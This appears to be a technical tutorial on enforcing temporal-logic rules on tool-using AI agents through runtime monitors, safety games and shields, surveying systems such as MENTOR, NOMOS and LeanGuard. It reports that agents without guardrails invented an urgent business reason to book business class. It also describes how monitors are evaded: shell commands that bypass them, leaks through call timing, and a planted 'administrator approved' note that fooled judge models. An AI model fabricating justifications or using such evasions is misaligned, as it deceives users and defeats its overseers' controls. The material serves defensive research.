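When the model produces text without a tool call, the program running the agent loop can hold the text back and use the monitor to check whether {*e*} is allowed. If it isn't, the program calls the model again with a message that a log entry is missing.

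Every session that ends through an allowed end event satisfies the whole LTLf rule, because the only possible continuation is {*e*}{*e*}…. But the formula also requires the session to end eventually, and the monitor cannot enforce that, because the formula's safety closure contains the trace in which the agent pays and then looks up invoices forever.

The end event also reveals when a rule uses U where it should use W. The mail rule blocks the same calls with either operator, so the mistake had no visible effect without the end event. Now, if an employee asks only what she earns, the monitor blocks the end of the session until a manager approves an email, even though nobody wants to send one.

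### Four verdicts

A monitor can also report what would happen if the session ended now. On infinite traces, the verdict for the payment rule was always "?". In *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010), Bauer and colleagues present a logic with four verdicts, which later work adapted to LTLf:

| Verdict | Does the trace so far satisfy the rule? | Could a continuation change that? |
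|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | yes | no |
| currently satisfied | yes | yes |
| currently violated | no | yes |
| permanently violated | no | no |

Winkler and colleagues describe how to obtain the verdicts from a deterministic finite automaton for the LTLf formula. An accepting state means "permanently satisfied" if every state reachable from it is accepting, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. A non-accepting state means "permanently violated" if no accepting state is reachable from it, and "currently violated" otherwise.

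To get such an automaton from the Büchi automaton, Spot marks as accepting every state from which the session may end, then removes the end event. For the payment rule, the result is our original two-state automaton read as an ordinary finite automaton, with "nothing owed" accepting and "log owed" non-accepting. A newer program, Spot's *ltlf2dfa*, translates LTLf directly into a deterministic finite automaton.

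Under the payment rule, the verdict is "currently violated" after an unlogged payment and "currently satisfied" after the log entry, but it never becomes permanent. Winkler and colleagues nevertheless call every LTLf formula monitorable. A monitor can always tell whether ending the session now would satisfy the rule, but their claim cannot mean that a permanent verdict is always reachable, as the definition for infinite traces requires.

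In terms of these verdicts, the monitor with an end event blocks any call that would make the verdict "permanently violated", and blocks the end event unless the rule is permanently or currently satisfied.

### ContrAgent

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use the four verdicts in a system called ContrAgent. Each of its rules is a contract made of two LTLf formulas, an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is about the agent's environment, for example that a policy service supplies valid refund limits. The guarantee is what the agent must do when the assumption holds, such as keep refunds within those limits.

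Each formula corresponds to a deterministic finite automaton. After every action, ContrAgent combines the two verdicts into one value for the contract:

- IDLE, if the assumption is permanently violated;
- FAIL, if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not;
- ACTIVE, in every other case.

ACTIVE therefore covers both an agent that has logged all its payments and one that still has to log a payment. When the session ends, "currently violated" becomes final. If the assumption holds and the log entry is missing, the contract changes from ACTIVE to FAIL.

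Online, ContrAgent checks each proposed call and blocks any that would permanently violate an assumption or a guarantee. A contract can instead specify a safer replacement or referral to a human. Offline, the same checkers replay a recorded trace and return the values at its end. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two uses agree for safety guarantees, meaning that if the assumption holds, a finished trace fails exactly when one of its prefixes has already failed.

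A session can violate a guarantee that is not a safety property even though every prefix could still have been extended to satisfy it. On finite traces, some deadlines are guarantees of this kind. With the strong next, G(*p* → X *l*) requires a log entry immediately after each payment. A session that ends with a payment violates this rule, although the next call could have been the log entry. With the weak next, the rule is a safety property, but a payment that ends the session needs no log entry.

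Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation can detect violations later than the definitions require. It uses formula progression instead of full automata and reports a permanent violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". Under the audit rule, it might therefore let the agent close an empty log.

ContrAgent also checks each contract separately, so it would make the same mistake if the auditors' rule F *c* and the security team's rule G(*x* → G ¬*c*) were two contracts. Before using its contracts, it tests whether they can all hold together, but these two pass because an agent can satisfy both by writing an entry before it closes the log.

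### What to do about an open duty

Refusing to end the session gives the strongest guarantee, because no session can end normally with a duty unmet. But if the logging service is down, the agent cannot write the entry or finish, so the user keeps waiting. A rule can prevent this by allowing an alternative, such as handing the case to a human, *h*: G(*p* → F(*l* ∨ *h*)).

When the agent must meet a duty with its next action, ContrAgent tells it immediately and rejects any other call. At the end of the session, ContrAgent sends a message for each open duty without a deadline, telling the agent to perform it. If the agent does not, the contract fails and ContrAgent reports the failure. The session can end even when the logging service is down, but a person then has to find the failure report and add the missing entry.

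AgentLTL leaves such duties to offline scoring. Elkoussy and Perez call a constraint enforceable online if it has at least one bad prefix, and check all others only on the completed trace. They classify whole constraints, so an enforceable one can still contain a duty that the monitor cannot enforce. BranchCalled, for example, requires the agent to call one tool and forbids it to call another. The monitor can block the forbidden call, but only the offline check can establish that the agent never made the required one.

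Each violated constraint lowers the compliance score by its share of the total weight. If the log duty has weight 3 out of 12, a session that violates only that duty scores 0.75. By the time the score is available, the agent can no longer write the missing log entry.

Keeping the session open is probably justified when the agent has not yet written a payment log that auditors rely on, but a lower score may be enough when it omits a citation after a web search.

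### Sessions that end without asking, or never end

An agent can crash after a payment, the connection can time out, or the user can close the window. In these cases nobody proposes an end event, so the monitor has nothing to refuse, and a reminder is useless if no agent is running to receive it. An offline check can find the missing entry only if the record survives and there is some way to tell that the session is over. The record {*p*}∅ is the same whether the agent has crashed or is about to write the entry.

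A contract can at least separate these failures from the agent's own. If its assumption is that the connection stays up, a lost connection gives IDLE instead of FAIL. The payment is still unlogged, so the company also needs a program outside the agent that saves the active states after every call and writes the missing entry when a session breaks off in the "log owed" state.

Enforcement can also end a session with duties unfinished. In Elkoussy and Perez's soft-block setting, the harness ends a run after three violations of the same constraint. They warn that stopping a procedure partway can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

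An agent can also continue indefinitely without trying to end the session, so the usual safeguard is to limit its tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez allow 10*d* + 10 calls at difficulty level *d*, which is 20 at the easiest level. If the program simply stops the agent at the limit, a duty can remain open, as it can after a timeout.

We can instead add the limit to the rule by requiring *e* to be true from event 21 on, which gives every duty a deadline. If the agent still owes a log entry after 19 events, the monitor blocks every call except one that writes the entry. This makes the automaton larger because it has to count the events.

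Blocked calls never enter the trace, so they don't count towards this limit, and an agent could keep proposing the same forbidden look-up. The program therefore needs a separate limit on refusals. If the agent reaches it, the session ends with the log entry still missing.

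## Tool results the monitor cannot block, and dead ends

A monitor can refuse a call or an attempt to end the session, but it cannot refuse a tool result, because the tool has already run. The active-state test does not account for this difference. A call passes if some continuation is legal, even one that depends on a web page or a manager and that the agent cannot bring about.

### A legal request with an illegal result

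Suppose a company wants to keep instructions planted on web pages out of any session that contains confidential records. Let *r* be true when the agent reads a confidential record, and *u* when a result from an untrusted source enters the session. The rule is

G(*r* → G ¬*u*).

Its automaton has two states, "nothing read" and "record read", and both are live. A confidential read moves it from the first to the second, which has no transition for a letter containing *u*. In the following session, the agent opens the salary file and then follows a link from an internal document. The link might lead to the company's own site or to an external one.

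| Event | Letter | Decision | Active states afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent opens the salary file | {*r*} | allow | record read |
| the file's contents arrive | ∅ | none possible | record read |
| agent requests the linked page | ∅ | allow | record read |
| a page from an outside site arrives | {*u*} | none possible | none |

The request passes the test because the page could have come from the company's site. When the outside page arrives, the set becomes empty and the agent has violated the rule. An empty set has no successors, so the monitor would refuse every later call, too late to prevent the violation. The monitor needs a separate instruction for this case, such as stopping the session and alerting a person.

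ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, stores each tool result in the record of its call, in a field that stays empty until the tool returns. This does not solve the problem, because the monitor has to decide while part of the letter is still missing.

### Controllable and uncontrollable events

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013) divide events into those a monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, and those it can only observe, which we will call uncontrollable. Their examples of uncontrollable events are the tick of a clock and an administrator's decision to give a user new permissions. In an agent's session, tool calls and attempts to end the session are controllable, while tool results, user messages, timeouts and managers' decisions are not.

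A monitor can still take uncontrollable events into account. One policy in the paper forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can prevent neither the failure nor the passing of time, but it can count clock ticks and block logins until enough ticks have passed. A second policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. No monitor can enforce this policy because, as with Schneider's deadline in seconds, it cannot stop time from passing.

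Basin and colleagues call a policy enforceable if a monitor can prevent every violation without ever stopping an execution that complies. They prove that this is possible exactly when three conditions hold:

- in every execution that violates the policy, including finite ones, the violation already becomes inevitable at some controllable event;
- a computer can decide which finite prefixes still have a compliant continuation;
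- the empty execution complies.

The web-page rule is a safety property, but it fails the first condition. After the agent requests the page, the session can still comply, and the violation becomes inevitable only when *u* arrives. For policies in LTL, testing enforceability is PSPACE-complete, so the test needs only polynomial memory, but known algorithms may take exponential time. A company can run the test once, before it installs the rule.

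Whether an event is controllable depends on the software around the model. If that software can discard a page before the model reads it, *u* becomes controllable and the monitor can enforce the rule as written. This works for web pages because the harm comes from the model reading them, but discarding a result such as "payment failed" does not undo the failure.

If the software can't discard the result, the company has to enforce a stricter rule, as it did when it gave the agent a deadline for log entries. Blocking every web request would be strict enough, but it would also stop the agent from browsing even when it hasn't read anything confidential. Modeling the problem as a game between the agent and its environment gives the least restrictive rule that works.

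### The safety game

The game distinguishes between a continuation that is possible and one that the system can guarantee. *Monitoring Realizability*, by Ehlers and Finkbeiner, illustrates this with a car's ignition controller. The controller must answer each ignition request with a spark, must charge a coil before each spark, and may charge the coil only when a request comes in. If it fails to charge the coil after a request, a legal continuation still exists because the driver may turn the key again, but the controller cannot make the driver do so.

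Their monitor reports "unrealizable" in this situation, meaning the environment can now force a violation. If another request comes and the controller charges the coil, the verdict returns to "realizable", meaning the controller can again guarantee compliance. The other two verdicts are "violation", when no legal continuation remains, and "fulfilled", when every continuation is legal. An agent that has read the salary file and then requests an unknown page is in the "unrealizable" situation until the page arrives.

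To prevent this situation, we treat the session as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses the results. A position consists of the active states, whose move it is and, if it is the environment's move, which call is waiting for a result. Suppose the agent can look things up in internal systems, read confidential records and request web pages, and only web pages can be untrusted. The game then has six positions besides the violation.

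| Position | Record read? | Whose move | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | agent | internal look-up (to 2), web request (to 3), confidential read (to 4) |
| 2 | no | environment | internal result (to 1) |
| 3 | no | environment | trusted page (to 1), untrusted page (to 1) |
| 4 | yes | environment | internal result (to 5) |
| 5 | yes | agent | internal look-up or confidential read (to 4), web request (to 6) |
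| 6 | yes | environment | trusted page (to 5), untrusted page (violation) |

We start with all six positions and repeatedly delete the bad ones. A position where the environment moves is bad if at least one result leads to a violation or to a deleted position. A position where the agent moves is bad only if no legal call leads to a remaining position.

The first pass deletes position 6, because an untrusted page would violate the rule. The second pass keeps position 5, because the agent can still make an internal look-up there after losing the web request. No other position has a move to 6, so the procedure stops. Positions 1 to 5 form the safe region, and the monitor blocks any call that leaves it. The agent may therefore request web pages only until it reads a confidential record.

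Deletions can also spread backwards. Suppose the salary file lists amounts in a foreign currency, and a second rule requires the agent to fetch the exchange rate from the web in its next call after a confidential read.

1. The first pass deletes position 6, as before.
2. The second deletes position 5, because the only legal call there now leads to 6.
3. The third deletes position 4, because its only result leads to 5.
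4. In the fourth pass, position 1 loses the confidential read but keeps its other two calls, so the procedure stops.

Positions after the exchange rate has arrived remain, but the agent can reach them only through position 6. The monitor now blocks the agent from opening the salary file at all. An active-state monitor would allow both the read and the web request, so whether the agent complied would depend on which page arrived. The company can repair the rules by letting the agent fetch the exchange rate first.

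The procedure gives the right region for two reasons. From every remaining position, the agent has a call that stays inside the region, and no result leads outside it, so tool results can never cause a violation. From a deleted position, whatever the agent calls, the results can lead to a violation or leave it without a legal call. This takes at most as many moves as there were passes before the deletion. A monitor that allowed more calls would therefore sometimes rely on favorable results to avoid a violation or a dead end.

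Computer scientists call a monitor of this kind a shield. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shielding, the standard construction uses the "maximally permissive" strategy of the safety game, which lets the agent choose any action that stays inside the safe region.

Each position must include the whole set of active states, since later results can prove any single guess wrong. The example also assumes the agent waits for each result. If it could open the salary file while a web page was still loading, the positions would have to record every unfinished call, and the monitor would have to block the read until the page had loaded.

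### What the game costs

A program that counts the moves remaining at each position needs to process each move only once, so solving the game for a safety rule takes time proportional to the game's size. In the worst case, that size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as it is for a deterministic monitor, because both need a separate entry for each set of active states. Short rules give much smaller games, and the company solves each game once, before any session starts.

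A rule with liveness requirements needs a harder game, because the agent could stay in safe positions forever without doing what the rule requires. The usual method converts the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, which numbers each state and accepts a run if the highest number that appears infinitely often is even. Ehlers and Finkbeiner use a construction that gives up to 2^O(2ⁿ *n* log *n*) states for a formula of length *n*. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that any method of solving the problem for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

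A monitor that only blocks calls cannot enforce the duty, even after solving the harder game, because the agent may ignore its winning strategy and keep making other calls that leave that strategy available.

### From a manual to a game: MENTOR

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines blocking with advice about what to do next. The system starts from a manual written for human employees. In the main example, an agent books business trips under three rules: it must check the distance before any booking, it may not book flights for trips under 500 km, and it may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

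MENTOR builds its game before the agent starts work:

1. One language model translates the manual into temporal formulas and conditions on the arguments of calls. A second writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not.
2. An ordinary program compares the formulas' verdicts with these labels. The translating model can revise a formula or contest a label, and a third model settles the remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is evidence for the translation but does not prove it correct.
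3. The system converts the formulas into a game with finite-trace semantics. Each position stores the formulas that the rest of the session must satisfy, as in formula progression.
4. At each of the agent's positions, the system marks some tools as unsafe and some as progressing. An unsafe tool breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and a progressing tool brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.

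A traveller asks for a trip from Toronto to Chicago. At first, booking a train, booking a flight and ending the session are unsafe, while checking the distance counts as progressing. The environment then sets the distance. If it is under 500 km, flights on this route become unsafe. Here it is 700 km, so booking a flight counts as progressing, but ending the session stays unsafe until a booking succeeds. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

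The game only covers the choice of tool. A solver checks the arguments and, if the monitor blocks a call because of them, searches for values that the rules permit. If the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, the solver keeps the route and proposes economy.

Calls that are safe but not progressing still run. MENTOR adds a reminder to their results that lists the open duties and suggests a progressing call, so the agent can decide when to fulfill those duties. It also blocks the session from ending while a duty is open, up to a limit. In the experiments on MANTRA, one of its benchmarks, agents could make 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped blocking the end of the session after 25. If every booking attempt failed, the duty would stay open until that limit, and the agent could then end the session without fulfilling it.

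If the company controls the model's text generation, MENTOR can also intervene before the model finishes writing a call. It gives zero probability to any piece of text that can only continue into the name of an unsafe tool. It also raises the probability of progressing calls, and raises it further with each step the agent delays one. MENTOR restricts each argument separately, and two permitted values can form a forbidden combination, so it still checks the finished call.

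### What to say after a block

In classical control theory, when a supervisor disables an event, the event does not occur. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), which applies that theory to tool calls, notes that a language agent whose call is refused receives an error message and may propose the call again. The wording of that message can therefore determine whether the agent finishes its task.

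Anand and colleagues found that agents often got stuck when a guardrail blocked a call without suggesting an alternative. In one task, a user asked for a business-class flight that he wasn't entitled to under the rules. AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy. In five runs, the agent booked nothing.

An explanation alone may not be enough. In another task, DynaGuard's judge model blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple look-ups, because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation. The manual did not require confirmation for that task. The judge's input included the calls that had run but not the blocked ones, so the agent often got the same explanation when it repeated a call.

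When MENTOR refuses a call, its message quotes the rule the call would break and gives a specific call to make instead. For example, if the agent tries to book a train too early, the message quotes the rule about distance checks and gives the `check_distance` call with both cities filled in. If the game has been solved, a monitor can find such a call by running the same forward search that found the missing audit entry, but only within the safe region.

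But explaining how to satisfy a rule can also help an agent get around it. In the business-class task, the booking tool returned an error message saying that business class required an urgent business need, and agents without a guardrail often invented one. MENTOR suggested economy and did not mention the exception. In the one run where the agent invented a reason anyway, MENTOR blocked the call because the user had never given that reason. A message should therefore suggest steps that the agent can carry out, and the monitor should take facts such as the traveller's reason from the user or a tool.

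Ray shows that when a monitor's refusals influence an agent's later proposals, recordings of the agent without a monitor may not be enough to determine how safe and useful it will be with one.

### Rules with no way out

Advice cannot help the agent if no permitted call leads to its goal. Suppose the company installs the mail rule, G(*r* → (¬*s* W *a*)), but doesn't give the agent a tool for requesting approval or tell managers how to grant it. Then *a* can never become true, so after the first confidential read, the monitor blocks every outside mail for the rest of the session. Each block is correct, and the active-state set never becomes empty because sending nothing satisfies the rule.

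The safety game does not reveal the problem either, because an agent can stay in the safe region forever by doing nothing useful. We also have to include the task, which is that the agent must be able to read a record and later send a mail, F(*r* ∧ F *s*), and the fact that no approval can arrive, G ¬*a*. No trace satisfies both formulas and the mail rule, so a satisfiability test run before installation finds the mistake. If the task were only F *s*, the test would miss it, because the agent can still send mail before it reads anything confidential.

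Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found similar dead ends in rules that a language model extracted from written policies. One policy told a shop's customer-service agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never help anybody.

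NOMOS finds this mistake with a table that lists, for each condition, the tools that can make it true. If a rule blocks one of those tools until the condition holds, NOMOS removes that tool from the rule. If the condition needs a tool and the agent has none of those listed, NOMOS rejects the whole rule. The check uses only set operations on tool names and needs no game or solver.

Yu and colleagues had the model extract candidate rules for a shop and an airline:

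| | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 53 | 79 |
| Rules that blocked their own enabling tool | 4 | 0 |
| Rules whose condition no available tool could satisfy | 0 | 5 |
| All structural defects | 7 | 29 |

The other structural defects included rules that would have permanently blocked a tool because they depended on an argument it did not have. A larger, frontier-scale model also produced a dead end when it extracted rules for the airline. Its rule required authentication before the agent could use any of its 14 tools, but none of those tools could authenticate anyone.

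NOMOS checks each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. For example, one rule might forbid an identity check before the user has given consent, while another forbids asking for consent before the identity check. With *c* for consent and *i* for the identity check, the rules are

(¬*i* W *c*) ∧ (¬*c* W *i*).

If the agent makes one call at a time, neither event can come first. The rules are still satisfiable, because an agent that triggers neither event complies with both. As with the missing approval tool, we find the deadlock by adding the task, here F *i*, and testing all the formulas together. Yu and colleagues confirm that a file with two rules of this kind passes their checks.

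NOMOS can also replay the rules on recordings of the agent working without them. A telephone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. In the replay, the rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful sessions, so NOMOS flagged the rule.

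*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) keeps a separate "halt" action available in every state, so the agent always has a permitted action. Its algorithm also gives priority to restrictions that leave a route to the goal, but it guarantees only the option to halt.

### The price of caution

The game treats the environment as an opponent, which can make a monitor useless if the agent depends on an unreliable service. Suppose every payment must be logged before the session ends, and the logging tool sometimes returns an error. The game allows the environment to return an error every time, so no position with an unlogged payment is winning. A monitor that blocks every call leading to a losing position would refuse all payments, even though the logging tool almost always works.

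The company could avoid this by assuming in the formula that the tool eventually succeeds. It could also accept a handover to a person instead of the log entry, if the handover always works. Approvals raise the same problem. An agent can't guarantee that it will send an email that needs a manager's consent, because the manager may refuse. Its goal should be to send the email or tell the user about the refusal.

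The game also needs a list of the results each tool can return. If the list omits a possible result, the guarantee fails. For example, the web-page game assumed that internal look-ups are always trusted, but an internal wiki may contain text copied from an outside site. If the list includes impossible results, the monitor blocks calls unnecessarily. A tool that can fetch pages only from the company's own site should therefore have its own entry, so the agent can keep using it after reading a confidential record. An active-state monitor doesn't need this list, and it is sufficient when only the agent's own calls can break the rule.

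*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* replaces the worst case with probabilities estimated from data. Its algorithm starts by permitting every action and removes actions until an upper bound on the risk falls below a chosen limit. In a test on a small grid representing an agent's possible states, a route to the goal remained open with the limit set at 10%.

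Estimated probabilities suit the logging tool, because its past failures are a reasonable guide to its future ones. They suit web pages less well, because an attacker can choose what a page contains and when the agent finds it. It is realistic to assume the worst case for web pages, and blocking web requests after a confidential read is probably worth the inconvenience.

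## From real tool calls to true or false propositions

The central theorem is about letters. It guarantees that the letters of the calls that run never form a bad prefix. This protects salaries and payments only if the letters describe what actually happens, which requires five things:

- every action that matters passes through the monitor;
- the labeller gives each event the right letter;
- each tool does what its label implies;
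- the events have a definite order;
- the formula means what its author intended.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that an agent's completed actions satisfy a safety property if four conditions hold. Every action with an effect must pass through a point where the monitor can hold it. Checks and effects must happen one at a time. The monitor must reject every call that would violate the property. Finally, a rejection or a crash of the monitor must stop the call. The first condition fails if the agent can reach even one tool by another route. The last fails if the system "fails open", letting calls through when the monitor times out.

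A monitor may also observe a call without being able to stop it. Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, can attach in two ways to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard connection between agents and tools. In one mode, it holds each request until the monitors have responded. In the other, it only receives a copy of the request and cannot stop the tool, even if the copy arrives before the tool runs. Similarly, when a remote agent reports on a delegated task, the monitors receive events but cannot control what the agent does.

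General-purpose tools are harder to cover. If the mail assistant can run shell commands, a single command can read the salary file and upload it to a website. The labeller would have to work out what a program does from its text, which is impossible in general. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with policies written in the proof language Lean. It blocks calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, including general shell commands. For *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a tool for running arbitrary Python code from one of their benchmarks and required each policy to restrict the permitted shell commands. Both solutions reduce what the agent can do.

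Tiffany and colleagues point out that even if a monitor covers every tool call, a hijacked agent could still leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

### Labels that rest on evidence

The letters must keep every fact that the rule depends on. According to Ferrando, a monitor can always answer correctly from the letters if and only if any two histories with the same letters require the same answer. If two histories have the same letters but only one violates the rule, the monitor gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them.

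Leaving out events can break this condition. Suppose the labeller drops look-ups because the payment rule does not mention them. The agent could then make any number of look-ups without using up the three calls allowed before a log entry is due.

The labeller also needs a more reliable source than the model's own text, because a planted instruction may contain a false claim that the customer has already approved a payment. In LeanGuard, a trusted program takes the facts about orders and accounts from the company's database. A customer's confirmation counts only if it arrives through a trusted channel, and the agent can use it only once, for the exact proposal it covers.

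Sometimes the evidence needed to label a proposition is missing. Suppose a rule allows mail unless the recipient is on a blocklist, and the blocklist service is down. If the labeller marks "the recipient is on the list" as false, the mail goes out. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from "false" and allows a call only if every relevant check finishes without an error.

An automaton can handle uncertain labels just as cautiously. If the labeller cannot determine whether a file is confidential, the monitor keeps two sets of active states, one for each possible letter, and blocks any call that would empty either set. Under the mail rule, one set contains "free to send" and the other "approval needed", so the monitor blocks outside mail until an approval arrives. The sets must stay separate, because a merged set would still contain "free to send" and the mail would go out. Each set needs only one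 surviving state, but both sets need one because either letter could be correct. The monitor therefore also rejects some harmless calls, as Ferrando notes for ambiguous requests in general.

A label must also distinguish a request from its result. Suppose *l* becomes true when the agent asks to write a log entry, and the logging tool then returns an error. The monitor moves to "nothing owed", but the log contains no entry. It is safer to wait for the tool to report success before labeling an event that removes a duty or restriction, and to label an event that creates one as soon as the agent makes the request.

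Refused requests need to be recorded separately from completed actions. Ferrando describes a monitor that reads both and enforces the rule "no unapproved request is ever made". One refused attempt violates this rule permanently, so the monitor blocks every later request, including approved ones. Our monitor avoids this by leaving blocked calls out of the trace, and the company can still keep them in an audit log.

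### Approval for this recipient

Suppose that after the agent reads confidential data, it may write to an outside address only once a manager has approved that address. If a single proposition *a* stands for "an approval arrives", approving Ana's address would also let the agent write to Ben's.

For a short, fixed list of addresses, the company could give each address its own propositions. But the agent might write to any address, so the rule would need infinitely many propositions, which a Büchi automaton can't handle because its alphabet is finite. The company could instead use the single proposition "this recipient already has approval". The labeller would then have to remember earlier approvals and reads, which moves part of the rule into code that the theorem does not cover.

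One solution is to run a copy of the same small automaton for each address. For an address *x*, the rule is

G(*r* → (¬*s*ₓ W *a*ₓ)),

where *s*ₓ is true when the agent mails *x* and *a*ₓ when an approval for *x* arrives. The monitor creates a copy when an address first appears. The confidential read may have happened before that, so the monitor also keeps a default copy for all the addresses it has not met, and each new copy starts from the default's active states.

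| Event | Decision | Copy for Ana | Default copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent opens the salary file | allow | not yet created | approval needed |
| approval for Ana arrives | none needed | free to send | approval needed |
| agent mails Ana | allow | free to send | approval needed |
| agent mails Ben | block | free to send | approval needed |
| agent opens the pension file | allow | approval needed | approval needed |
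| agent mails Ana again | block | approval needed | approval needed |

A confidential read names no recipient, so it updates every copy. A message to both Ana and Ben goes out only if Ana's copy and Ben's copy both allow it. Separate monitors can miss conflicts between rules, but these copies cannot conflict because an agent can satisfy all of them by sending no more messages. The monitor can save memory by deleting any copy whose active states match the default's.

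LeanGuard separates histories in a similar way. Its temporal operators can cover only events that concern the same customer, conversation or order, so reading one order does not count as having read another.

### States paired with stored values

Separate copies work when each event includes the value it concerns, but sometimes the monitor cannot yet determine which earlier result a later call will use. Sapien handles these cases with configurations that each pair an automaton state with stored values.

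In Sapien, a language model writes a policy for each task as a regular expression, a pattern that describes the permitted sequences of calls. Sapien compiles this pattern into a nondeterministic finite automaton and tracks every possible configuration, much as our monitor tracks active states. It does not need a Büchi automaton because the sequences are finite.

In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from the company Acme to the accounting department and to answer a question from Bob. For each job, the agent searches the mailbox and then acts on a message it found. The policy does not restrict the search terms, so the first search could belong to either job.

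| Call | Possible configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| search for "Bob", which returns result 1 | result 1 is for forwarding; or result 1 is for the reply |
| search for "Acme", which returns result 2 | 1 is for forwarding and 2 for the reply; or 2 is for forwarding and 1 for the reply |
| forward message 9 | forwarding is complete, and 1 is for the reply |
| reply to message 7 | both jobs are complete |

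After the second search, both configurations are in the same automaton state and differ only in their stored values. The policy allows the agent to forward a message only if the stored result identifies it as the Acme invoice. Message 9 passes this test with result 2 but not with result 1, so the monitor discards the configuration with result 1. If the monitor had kept only that configuration after the first search, it would have blocked the correct call. If the agent now tries to forward message 9 again, no configuration allows it.

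Sapien checks each call before running it but updates the configurations only when the result arrives, because it may need to store that result. The number of configurations can grow quickly. With five jobs of this kind and five unrestricted searches, there would be 5! = 120 ways to match results to jobs.

Stored values also make trimming less effective. After two searches, the automaton still has a path to the end of both jobs, so its state is live. But if neither search found the Acme invoice, no stored result can satisfy the test for forwarding, and the policy does not allow a third search. Trimming the automaton cannot remove this dead end, because whether the state is a dead end depends on the data.

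### Rules that no program can analyse

Before installing a rule, a company might want to know whether the rule can ever block anything. If the rule is a finite automaton, searching its graph gives the answer. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a general method would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

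Ordinary rules can need counters of this kind. Enforcing a rule that requires a separate log entry for each payment means counting unlogged payments, and a similar rule for support tickets means counting open ones. A particular rule may still be easy to analyse, and a monitor can easily update its counters during a session, but the company loses the guarantee that its tests before installation, such as trimming and checking satisfiability, will work for every rule.

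Ray also describes a more limited class of rules that a program can always analyse using memory polynomial in the size of the rule. The counters in these rules only go up, and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. A rule about a recipient may use only that recipient's data. The class includes authentication before access, daily transfer limits for each recipient, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

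The analysis works for two reasons. Once a counter exceeds the largest number in the rule, its exact value no longer matters, so the program has only finitely many cases to consider. The program also needs to analyse only one recipient, because every recipient is subject to the same rule and none affects another.

Even a small extension can remove this guarantee. If a rule can compare the number of payments with the number of log entries, the difference between these two rising counts behaves like a single counter that goes up and down.

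### Propositions that a model has to judge

A program can check exactly whether an address belongs to the company or an amount is below a limit. To decide whether a message contains personal data, it needs a classifier or a language model, which will sometimes be wrong.

One wrong label can affect the automaton's decisions for the rest of the session. If the labeller misses the agent reading the salary file, the mail monitor stays in "free to send" and allows every later mail. If the labeller wrongly marks a lunch menu as confidential, the agent needs approval before it can write to anyone outside. Under the stricter rule that forbids combining confidential reads with outside mail, the same mistake blocks outside mail for the rest of the session.

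Ray analyses the trade-off between these errors. A judge model gives each call a risk score, and the monitor blocks calls above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false blocks. For any permitted rate of missed violations, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and combining rules cannot reduce it further without more information about the call. The chance of missing at least one violation also grows with repeated attempts. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten violating calls gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

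Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were legitimate user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Over many random splits, Ray chose a threshold using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. With a target of at most 10% missed violations, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. With a target of 5%, the method blocked everything with every judge.

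The result for the 5% target probably reflects the small sample more than the quality of the judges. Half of the 35 attackers' goals is only 17 or 18 examples, and the usual formula for this kind of calibration requires at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, even if the judge catches every one. The instructions also lacked the context of real tool calls.

Context can make a large difference if the judge can use it. In another test, Ray paired identical tool calls, one instructed by the user and the other by a tool's output. A model with 0.5 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier half the time, no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56% of pairs, and one with 7 billion in 97%.

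An attacker can also write text for the judge to read. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the rate of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested.

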